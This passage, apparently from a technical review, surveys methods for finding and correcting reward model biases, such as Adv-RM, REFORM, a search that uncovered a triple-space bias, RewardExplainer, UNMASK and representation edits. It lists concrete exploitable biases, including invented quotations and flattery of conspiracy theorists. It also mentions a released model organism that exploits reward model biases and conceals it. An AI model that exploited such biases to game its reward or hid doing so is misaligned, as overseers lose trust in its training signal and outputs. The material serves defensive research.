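Adv-RM cannot find a fault that the target and the comparison model have in common, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why by dividing each model's score into a response's true quality q, an error c that all the models share and an error u that is specific to one model:

R₁ = q + c + u₁

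R₂ = q + c + u₂

The gap between the two models' scores is u₁ − u₂, the difference between their individual errors, so any error they share cancels out. If both models overrate flattery by three points, the gap won't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based on the scores alone can separate a response's quality from the shared error, because adding any amount to one and subtracting it from the other leaves both scores unchanged. Separating them requires outside information, such as a human verdict or an automatic check of a maths answer.

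Adv-RM's weighted objective does not escape this limit. Substituting the two scores into it, with λ at 10, gives:

R₁ − 10R₂ = −9(q + c) + u₁ − 10u₂

Quality and shared error appear only as a sum, so a terrible response with a quality of −3 and a shared bonus of 3 counts the same as an average response with no bonus. Training gives the attack policy no incentive to write the terrible response, and will move the policy away from shared exploits, because the comparison model's high score for them reduces the attack reward.

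The last term in this formula creates the opposite problem. When the comparison model wrongly underrates a response by one point, the attack reward rises by 10, compared with 9 for a real one-point drop in quality. A real drop also lowers the target's score, possibly below the threshold, but a mistake by the comparison model does not. The search could therefore collect good responses that the comparison model underrates, and Adv-RM would label them as rejected. The human evaluations suggest this was uncommon, but annotators did not prefer the ordinary response in about a fifth of the attacks on Nemotron 340B.

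Adv-RM misses more when the two models have more in common. Afrin and Shihab studied panels drawn from five reward models in three families, and found that the errors of four models were so strongly correlated that averaging them was worth only about 1.5 independent models. They measured errors against another reward model instead of true quality, which tends to make errors look more shared than they are. *Helping or Herding?* reached a similar conclusion by training policies. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but some forms of reward hacking still got high scores from every member of even the more varied ensembles.

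The comparison model in Bukharin and colleagues' simulation differed from the target only in the order of its training data. It still exposed faults on every test prompt, but it would probably have missed any bias in the labels that both models learned from. A comparison model with different pretraining and preference data would be a better choice.

### What else each search can miss

REFORM doesn't need a comparison model, but the policies that generate its responses can share the reward model's biases. If annotators favoured flattering answers, a policy trained on their choices will produce flattering answers, and REFORM will count them as good. If the reward model also gives them high scores, REFORM won't detect an error. The policy trained on reversed labels would tend to avoid flattery, so it is unlikely to produce the bad but flattering responses that would expose the bias.

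The policies can also write the wrong kind of response. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether each new version was still good or bad, but the check measured only harmfulness. The garbled refusal about the shampoo prank therefore counts as good, although most people would probably prefer the suggestion of glitter. The original labels can also be misleading. In the example about stealing personal data, even the dataset's chosen response describes several ways to do it. REFORM marks this response as better than the misspelt version, which is defensible as a comparison, but the response is hardly an example of good behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the new versions before retraining, which would catch some of these cases at extra cost.

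Both searches are limited to text that their policies are likely to write. REFORM can produce a word only if it is among the five most likely tokens at some point. A reward model that scores mentions of goblins too highly would probably go undetected, since "goblin" is rarely a likely continuation in an answer about tax. Adv-RM's attack policy can drift further from ordinary text, but reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only after the policy has produced it at least once. Because Adv-RM scores complete texts, it is better at finding exploits that depend on a whole response, such as missing punctuation. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers. A search restricted to natural language will largely miss these errors.

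A reward model that resists one search may remain vulnerable to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their retrained models against standard attacks. In their own experiments, they tried to make rejected responses outscore the chosen ones with up to 512 edits. Training a reward model against one method of swapping words reduced that method's success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%. The success rate of another method, which used a language model to suggest plausible replacements, fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. Combining four kinds of training gave the broadest protection, but the second method still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

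Neither Adv-RM nor REFORM explains why the reward model scored a response wrongly. Each produces a collection of responses, and somebody has to read them to notice that they lack punctuation or contain odd capitals. Even then, the reader can only guess at the cause. A response that repeats the prompt is also on topic, free of errors and written in the user's style, and any of these could have raised its score. Pathmanathan and Huang list this as a limitation and say that finding the reasons would take a separate analysis of the collected examples. Developers could test each possible reason with counterfactual pairs, but they would have to think of the reason first.

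## Searching for biases that can be stated in words

A language model can read a set of scored responses and suggest possible reasons for the high scores, for example that the reward model favours triple spaces between words. This description is more useful than a single response that fools the reward model. It may be wrong, but developers can test it by adding triple spaces to hundreds of other responses and measuring whether the scores rise. A person can quickly judge whether readers want triple spaces, and a simple program can look for them in training data or in a new policy's responses.

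### From scored responses to candidate biases

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the triple-space bias, searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They wrote 20 topics, including political opinions, workplace emails and Python debugging, and had language models generate prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a reward model's preferences can depend on what the user asks. In one check, adding a list raised the average score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts.

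Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork scored their responses. Another language model then read several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed features that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues didn't mention reward model biases in that model's instructions, so that it wouldn't just list the well-known ones. They also reversed the scores, so that the responses Skywork had scored highest looked like the worst. Because the language model was then trying to explain why those responses were bad, it was more likely to propose features that people would dislike.

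To test a candidate feature, GPT-5 mini added it to existing responses while changing as little else as possible. The original response usually lacked the feature, so the two versions formed a counterfactual pair. Wang and colleagues calculated two measures from these pairs:

R = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

J = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, with a tie counting as half

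The judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A feature counts as a bias if R is above 0 and J is below 0.5. For triple spaces in answers about politics, R averaged 1.16 on the final test prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that score difference gives the triple-spaced version a 76% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred it only 2% of the time (J = 0.02).

Wang and colleagues searched for features with a high R and a low J, but one candidate could do better on R and another on J. They first removed some of the candidates with the lowest R and the highest J. From the rest, they kept the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model wrote four variations of each, and the 16 competed with their variations in the next round. With 64 initial candidates and four rounds of variations, the search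 covered 320 descriptions per topic.

### How the search arrived at triple spaces

The triple-space bias began with a typo in one of the sampled responses about politics. The description then changed three times:

| Generation | Description | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
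| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

Skywork penalised typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias. They could survive because the first filter removes at most 40% of the candidates for a low R, and no candidate can have a J below 0.00. If Wang and colleagues had kept only candidates with a positive R, this line of candidates would have ended before it reached spacing.

The last two descriptions show why the search needs both measures. Extra spacing had the higher R, but the judge rejected triple spaces more consistently. The fall in R from 0.91 to 0.41 may be partly due to chance, because each generation was scored on a small new batch of prompts.

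Wang and colleagues later tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The spaces clearly raised the average score in 11 topics and lowered it in seven. The effect ranged from +2.37 when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed to −3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. A developer who tested only emails would have concluded that triple spaces generally lower Skywork's scores.

Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on Skywork's scores might never write such text, and so never exploit this bias. They still think the bias is worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which behaviours will appear during training.

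### How many of the biases held up

Any single rewriting model may have habits that affect the scores. Wang and colleagues therefore validated the surviving candidates on new prompts with rewrites from GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They also read the results and removed duplicates and features that people might want. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

They then tested these 17 on prompts that the search had never used. To pass, a candidate needed a significant result on each measure with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten candidates passed, including:

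- an invented quotation from an official or agency
- a false claim that the assistant learns continuously from its conversations
- an opening that promises objective analysis without political bias
- praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance as responsible scepticism

Of the seven that failed, two failed on both measures, two only on Skywork's preference and three only on the judge's. Ending with "Hope this helps!", for instance, raised the score by about 0.9, but the judge had no preference.

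Some of the failures probably came from using GPT-5 mini alone during the search. One candidate bias, using long paragraphs in lists of TikTok ideas, raised the score by 6.37 with GPT-5 mini's rewrites but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku's and 0.99 with Grok's. The search had apparently selected for something in the way GPT-5 mini makes this edit.

Two of the ten successes are also doubtful: advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory, and descriptions of mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. With Claude Haiku's rewrites, the judge slightly preferred the versions with these features, and with Grok's, Skywork did not clearly favour them. GPT-5 mini's rewrites were the only ones where Skywork favoured the features and the judge did not. Both candidates passed because the two measures could rely on different pairs of rewriters. Requiring the same two rewriters for both measures would have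 left eight confirmed biases.

### Whether the search misses much

Wang and colleagues compared their search, which selects the best descriptions and varies them in rounds, with a flat search that generated all 320 descriptions at once. They also tried an intermediate version with fewer rounds and more variations in each. The search with the most rounds found the strongest and most varied biases, and the flat search did worst. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

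Measuring what a search has missed is harder, because nobody has a complete list of a real reward model's biases. Researchers can solve this problem by planting a bias and checking whether the search finds it. Liu et al. and Yang et al. had already planted phrases, but they did so to test whether a training method could resist them.

Wang and colleagues planted biases tied to three features that a program could detect: an opening word like "Sure", section headings and lists. They used one reward model as both the target and the judge, adding a bonus for the feature in one role and subtracting it in the other. They also added random noise to stand in for the effects of all other features. The language model could still propose the planted feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the sampled responses included a fair share with the feature and a fair share without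 it. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact detection rates are uncertain.

This test covers only the first step of the search, and the planted features are among the best-known reward model biases. A language model might propose lists or cheerful openings regardless of the scores, which could explain why noise made so little difference. A harder test would run the whole search with a planted bonus for something unexpected, such as mentioning goblins.

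The triple-space results amount to an accidental test of this kind, and the search did poorly. Triple spaces clearly raised the score in 11 topics, but the search found this bias in only one. It missed the bias in the two topics where the effect was strongest, conspiracy theories and questions about the model's consciousness. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any "obvious and pervasive biases", but the triple-space bias is fairly pervasive in Skywork, though it may not be obvious.

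Researchers can also plant behaviour in a policy. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a language model that exploits reward model biases and conceals that it does so. Four teams had investigated an earlier model of this kind. The open version lets other researchers test whether their methods can uncover the hidden behaviour, although those methods would examine a policy's responses instead of a reward model's scores.

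### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both searches for biases and retrains reward models on the results, whereas Wang and colleagues did not retrain Skywork on the biases they found. It first trains a small language model, the explainer, to read two scored responses and describe what earned the higher score.

The explainer learned in two stages. It first imitated explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs of responses. These could be plausible but wrong, so the second stage tested the explainer's own explanations on 4,000 pairs. For each explanation, another language model added the described feature to the lower-scored response and removed it from the higher-scored one. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. The explainer then trained on the passing and failing explanations with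 direct preference optimisation (DPO), which made it more likely to give explanations like those that passed.

In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly. The suggested explanation was that the higher-scored response answered the question directly before adding context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scored response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from the higher-scored response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

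He and colleagues tested explainers on 300 new pairs for each reward model. With FsfairX as the target, explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both checks 48.4% of the time. The rate was 32.3% before the second stage of training and 35.6% for GPT-4o. About a quarter of explanations would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. The second stage helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed, so developers would have to check each one before relying on it.

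### The biases found in 50 pairs

To look for biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues ran an explainer on 50 pairs. They kept an explanation only if it passed both checks and came from a pair that the reward model had ranked differently from people. This second condition helps separate biases from good qualities, but it isn't enough, because the response that people rejected may still have had some real strengths. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered the remaining explanations, which left six potential biases. He and colleagues illustrate them by editing the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy":

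| Potential bias | Edit |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the 70% figure in another sentence |
| Polished wording | Changes "can expect" to "may anticipate" |
| Repeating the user's context | Begins by restating the earlier accuracy and the update |
| Broadening the scope | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive wording | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Precise uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of roughly 80 to 90% |

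The search was less open-ended than its description suggests. The instructions for writing explanations named length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and these correspond closely to three of the six biases. About a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from datasets of known reward hacking, including the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The other three biases (repeating the user's context, broadening the scope and adding precise uncertainty) are better evidence that the explainer can find biases nobody has named.

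### Retraining on the descriptions

He and colleagues then turned each description into training data the same way Bharadwaj and colleagues did, by having GPT-4o add the described feature to rejected responses. They started with 500 existing preference pairs per bias. In a separate check with GPT-4o, they kept a pair only if the chosen response was still better and only the rejected one had the feature. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs remained, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six biases would produce. They repeated the search for two other reward models and ended up with 811 pairs for FsfairX and 528 for a small Skywork model.

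They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and fine-tuned each reward model on the mixture. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Two benchmarks measured resistance to biases and reward hacking, and JudgeBench measured general ability:

| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
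|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX, ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX, targeted pairs added | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, targeted pairs added | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork 1.7B, original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B, ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
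| Skywork 1.7B, targeted pairs added | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, training on ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 71% of each model's total improvement. The descriptions made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 percentage points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B.

RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points of general ability, but it lost more when trained on ordinary pairs, so the targeted pairs probably did not cause the loss. The small Skywork model had the least room to improve. Training it on targeted pairs instead of ordinary ones improved its resistance to bias by less than half a point on either benchmark and lowered its general ability by 1.2 points.

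### Searching the preference data alone

Developers can also look for patterns in preference data before they train a reward model. *UNMASK* describes a method in which GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. GPT-4o writes each pattern in words and as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks that the code matches the description.

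UNMASK then runs the code on every example and tests whether the pattern is associated with the label. It keeps a pattern only if it multiplies the odds of a label by at least 1.5 and the association also holds on held-out data. Running the code takes little computation and always gives the same answer, whereas checking for something like invented details usually takes a language model or a person. But a line of code cannot easily capture a bias that depends on meaning.

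In the safety section of RewardBench 2, responses with an apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being chosen. This doesn't show that the apology is spurious, since refusing is usually the right answer to a dangerous request and refusals often include an apology. In the Focus section, the strongest patterns mostly involved length and formatting, and responses that showed them were more likely to be rejected.

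Developers also cannot tell from the data alone whether a reward model has learned a pattern. UNMASK has a second stage that edits patterns out of texts and measures how a trained model's predictions change, but its developers used this stage only on text classifiers. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, having a word like "always" in the first sentence and a word like "never" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, more than any other selected pattern. Removing this pattern did not significantly change the predictions of BERT or RoBERTa, the two classifiers they tested, though they had only 27 usable examples. Three other patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Reward models trained on the same preferences could differ in the same way, so developers would still need to test each one with counterfactual pairs.

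A search of the data can also miss biases that appear only when a reward model scores unfamiliar text. If no training response has triple spaces, UNMASK cannot find an association with them, but a reward model will still score a response that has them. None of the responses that Wang and colleagues sampled had triple spaces either. Their search found the bias only because it could vary an earlier idea and test the result on the reward model.

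### What else a rewrite changes

As with Crome's rewrites, adding a feature to a response often changes something else. The lower-scored answer about cattle contained the claim that they have wings, so the added sentence made the answer more accurate as well as more direct, and either change could have raised the score.

The same problem affects some of the biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed. Many of the original responses about conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour were very short refusals. In one pair, the original was "I can't help with that", and the rewrite added a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, which lengthened the response from 5 words to 18. Skywork may reward that suggestion specifically, or almost any addition to a curt refusal.

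Using three rewriters doesn't solve this, because all of them have to add words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the rewrites, and most scored 9 or 10 out of 10, but the rating allowed any change needed to add the feature. Developers could compare each rewrite with one that adds a neutral sentence of the same length. If both raised the reward model's score equally, the description would be wrong even though it had passed the test.

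### When a description is too narrow

A description can be accurate but cover only part of a bias. The search found that Skywork favoured invented quotations in answers about made-up events, but Wang and colleagues had to recognise the larger problem themselves. They wrote a broader description covering any specific but false details about the event. Quotations had raised the score by about 1.2 and false details raised it by 2.52, but the judge preferred the version with false details in only 15.6% of pairs.

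Triple spaces may also be a special case, since extra spacing in general raised the score during the search. If developers retrained Skywork only on responses with triple spaces, testing it on triple spaces could not show whether double spaces still raised its scores.

He and colleagues look for broader patterns by grouping similar explanations. From 100 pairs, they derived 15 general preferences for RM-Mistral-7B, including clear structure, friendly conversation and added background. Preferences this broad mix good and bad reasons for a high score. Structure, for example, helps many answers, so a developer could not simply train the reward model to ignore it.

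### The judge's influence on the results

The judge determines which of a reward model's preferences count as biases, and some of its decisions are debatable. In roughly four out of five pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the response that didn't suggest seeing a mental health professional. That suggestion could seem condescending to someone who wants a celebrity's death confirmed as a hoax, but it might be the most useful part of the response for a user who is frightened by what they believe.

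The search will also miss any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, such as a preference for flattery. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, as long as it is capable and shares human values, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people. But those are the biases this judge recognised, so they cannot show what it missed. Repeating the search with a different judge, or having people review a sample of the discarded candidates, could reveal some of the missed biases.

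## Correcting the reward model with what the search found

A search produces responses that the reward model probably scores wrongly. To correct the model, developers have to decide how each response should be scored, and then how to change the model so that it scores them that way. A mistake in either step can make the model worse on features that nobody meant to change.

### Choosing the label

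The easiest way to label the responses a search finds is to assume which ones are worse. Adv-RM labels every successful attack as worse than an ordinary response, without anyone reading either. He and colleagues assume less. They add the bias to a response that people had already rejected, so the chosen response should still be better even if the added feature is harmless.

Rewriting responses can make even this kind of label wrong. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the construction of JudgeBiasBench, one of the benchmarks that He and colleagues used. For features such as length and emotional tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the rejected response and removed it from the chosen one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, then compared the two rewritten responses, and the pair was kept only if it picked the one whose original version humans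 had preferred. Of 500 pairs per feature, 397 were kept for emotional tone but only 291 for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have disagreed with some of the human labels before the rewriting, but a developer who skipped this check could be training on many wrong labels.

Developers can also label a pair as a tie, but whether they should depends on which two responses they compare. If one response is an edited copy of the other, the label should reflect how the edit affects quality. The judge that Wang and colleagues used almost never preferred triple-spaced text, so the original should be labelled as better. A tie would teach the reward model that garbled spacing doesn't matter. The judge had no preference about ending with "Hope this helps!", so that pair should be a tie, because preferring the original would teach the reward model to penalise a harmless courtesy. If the pair instead compares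 a good response with a worse one that has the feature added, the good response should be preferred whichever feature was added, since a tie would teach the model to ignore the difference in quality.

A correct preference label still doesn't tell the model how far apart the scores should be. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can push a feature's value well below zero. The tie loss is lowest when the scores are equal, which gives training a place to stop. Developers could cover the cases in between by using the judge's verdicts as a soft label. If J is the share of verdicts for the edited version and d is its score minus the original's, then:

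loss = −J ln σ(d) − (1 − J) ln σ(−d)

This is the tie loss when J is 0.5 and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss when J is 0. For the false details that Skywork favoured, J was 0.156, so the loss would be lowest when the edited version scored 1.69 points below the original.

### How often judges share the bias

All of these labels except the bare assumption depend on a judge, and a model acting as judge may have the bias it is supposed to catch. Zhou and colleagues measured how often adding a feature reversed a verdict that had been correct. The table compares two language models from 2025 with two strong reward models:

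| Correct verdicts reversed (%) | Formatting | Length | Sycophancy | Specific-sounding detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 30.5 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 20.4 | 15.5 | 13.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 22.2 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 7.8 |

Claude would have been a useful judge of specific-sounding detail, but formatting misled it about as often as it misled the reward models. o4-mini's weak point was length. Some of these reversed verdicts are noise, since across all twelve kinds of bias the changes turned 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts right.

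*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) removes this noise by sending each unaltered prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that change anyway. The study tested seven language models as judges, five of them from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The decision models are much cheaper, which makes them attractive for labelling thousands of pairs. Each of the eight was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

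The 2026 language models were less biased, and swapping the order of the answers hardly affected them. But both kinds of judge made mistakes on the same prompts. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since several of the decision models are fine-tuned language models.

The choice of judge can reverse a label. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on answers that had been padded without being improved, with positive scores meaning a preference for the longer version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, so Gemini would tend to label padding as an improvement.

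People are better judges than models for biases that models are known to share. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which language models penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Reward models do this too, so a model judge would tend to confirm their errors. But Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments published by Chen and others in 2024 in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models.

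### One update by hand

Even with the right label, a correction can go wrong if the edit changes more than one feature. Suppose a reward model's score is 0.5 times the amount of odd spacing plus 0.5 times politeness. A search finds the spacing bias, and a language model adds one unit of odd spacing to a response. The rewrite also happens to raise politeness by 0.4. Developers add the pair to the training data with the original labeled as chosen and the rewrite as rejected.

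The original scores lower by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the model gives it a probability of σ(−0.7), or 0.33, of winning. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, with a step size of 1, changes each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − (1 − 0.33) × (amount in rejected − amount in chosen)

spacing: 0.5 − 0.67 × 1 = −0.17

politeness: 0.5 − 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.23

The weight on spacing has overshot zero, and politeness has lost more than half of its value by accident. The model now ranks the pair correctly, but the loss is still positive, so further steps continue in the same direction:

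| Correction | Weight on spacing | Weight on politeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step, preference label | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Three steps, preference label | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Training to a tie | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| One step, averaged over two opposite rewrites | −0.12 | 0.48 |

After three steps the model penalises politeness. Training to a tie stops earlier, but it still removes about half of the model's weight on politeness, because it equalises the scores of two responses that differ in politeness. In the last row, the first rewriter raises politeness and a second lowers it by 0.4, so the side effects nearly cancel.

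A real reward model has billions of parameters and takes far smaller steps, but its training follows the same rule. Each step lowers the score of every feature that distinguishes the rejected response from the chosen one, in proportion to how much the two differ in that feature.

### Retraining, fine-tuning or editing

Adv-RM and REFORM retrain the reward model from scratch on the corrections and all the original preference data, which limits how much the corrections can change the model. This option also takes the most compute. Fine-tuning the existing model takes less compute but is riskier. Continued training on the new pairs alone reduced REFORM's accuracy nearly to chance, although He and colleagues' fine-tuned models largely kept their general ability.

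A third option is to edit the reward model's internal representation. Fein and colleagues presented a simple version of this at the ICML conference in 2026. They collect pairs of responses with and without a feature and record the model's last internal state for each, a long list of numbers h. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p for the feature. They then remove some or all of the state's component along p before the model calculates its score:

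edited state = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the edit is equivalent to replacing w with w − α (w · p) p. It requires no training, and developers can undo it or change its strength at any time.

The problem with the rewrites also affects editing. If the average rewrite in the example adds one unit of spacing and 0.4 of politeness, removing that direction gives weights of −0.10 on spacing and 0.26 on politeness, the same as training to a tie.

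### What projection could and could not remove

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they took grade-school maths problems and checked how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The correct answer averaged either 171 or 477 words, and the wrong one 184. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit:

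| Reward model | Short correct answer (%) | Long correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |

DeBERTa had the familiar preference for long answers. Without that preference, it did no better than chance, so length had accounted for its apparent skill. The four newer models preferred short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long ones, and apparently overcorrected. The edit closed most of the gap in three of the four.

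The edit worked even better against the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and the edit removed almost all of this drop. All five models also favoured answers in certain positions within a list of options. The edit reduced this bias in some models, most of all in DeBERTa, but did little for others.

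The edit did not reliably reduce sycophancy. When users suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models agreed with the user in 24 to 63% of cases. On one set of reasoning tasks, the edit cut this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. But it also cut agreement from 57.0% to 16.8% when the user was right and the model would otherwise have been wrong. For the AllenAI model on maths, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

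A further test, in which Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' internal states, suggests why. In the four newer models, a classifier could separate long from short answers almost perfectly. After the researchers removed one direction, it did little better than chance in most of them. Even before any removal, classifiers struggled to separate agreeing with a wrong user from agreeing with a right one. The models seem to represent both as agreement, with no separate direction for agreeing with a wrong user.

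The fifth bias was a preference for text typical of particular language models. Its correlation with the score averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.37 for one pairing of reward model and language model. The bias also did not reduce to a single direction.

With the length edit, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that their edits do not significantly harm the models, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about as large as the whole gap between the five best reward models. The benefit when choosing the best of 64 responses was mixed. On maths, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and DeBERTa accounted for all the gain.

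### Choosing edits for each dataset

Fein and colleagues decide in advance which bias to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice, but only among seven predefined attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

BiasReducer first trains a small network on the differences between the internal states of chosen and rejected responses. One of the network's outputs has to track each attribute, and an extra output absorbs changes that all the rewrites have in common, so that the habits of the rewriting model don't end up in the attributes. The method then finds the direction C in which the internal state varies with an attribute and edits the final layer's weights:

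w_new = w − λ (w · C) / (C · C) × C

This is the same kind of edit as Fein and colleagues', with λ in place of α. For each attribute, BiasReducer picks the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits. It uses the responses in the new dataset but not the preference labels.

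The table shows average gains across five reward models, in percentage points. Both alternatives fine-tune the same models, one on data augmented in the style of RRM and the other on rewrites of the named attributes:

| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasReducer | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| RRM-style fine-tuning | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on rewrites | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |

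BiasReducer's gain of 18.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict is less impressive than it looks, because it raised average accuracy from 32.8% to only 50.8%, which is about chance. The benchmark also can't reveal overcorrection. Liu and colleagues built it from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a model that simply penalised length would get every pair right. RM-Bench Hard has the same limitation, because the right answer always has the plainer style. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a stronger edit with λ fixed at 1 gained 22.8 points on RM-Bench Hard, compared with 9.2 for the strength that BiasReducer chose. BiasReducer apparently passed over the stronger edit because it broke the 2-point limit.

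Policy training provides better evidence that the edits did not go too far. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with an edited reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results. Compared with training on the original reward model, average length fell from 331 to 285 words for one policy and from 318 to 291 for the other. Quality rose slightly for the first and stayed the same for the second, and both became less sycophantic. However, a policy can start exploiting features that these ratings do not cover.

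BiasReducer helps with an unnamed bias only after a search has described it. Developers could then add triple spaces as an eighth attribute, with a program to count them and rewrites that add or remove them. Fine-tuning needs much the same material, but it can also teach the reward model that a feature suits some prompts and not others, whereas BiasReducer's edit removes the same direction for every prompt.

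### Finding and limiting the damage

A correction can raise a reward model's average score while making the model worse in one category. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary pairs raised all three reward models' averages on RewardHackBench but lowered their scores on its sycophancy category by 2.4 to 5.2 points. Fine-tuning on the targeted pairs raised two models' sycophancy scores above their original levels but left the third model's score 2.4 points below. Developers therefore need to compare the model before and after on separate features, including those they did not try to change. In the worked example, testing the model on counterfactual pairs that differ only in politeness would reveal the accident.

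They also need controls in which the feature is appropriate. Extra spaces are useful for lining up the columns of a plain-text table, and a longer answer is better when the shorter one leaves something out. *Judging the Judges* includes a control for length in which the shorter answer is a truncated copy. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88 to 100% of cases, so even the judge that penalized padding did not penalize length itself. Fein and colleagues' cases in which the user is right are the equivalent control for sycophancy, and without them the edit would have looked successful on several tests. Some controls should also go into the training data, and others should be held back for testing.

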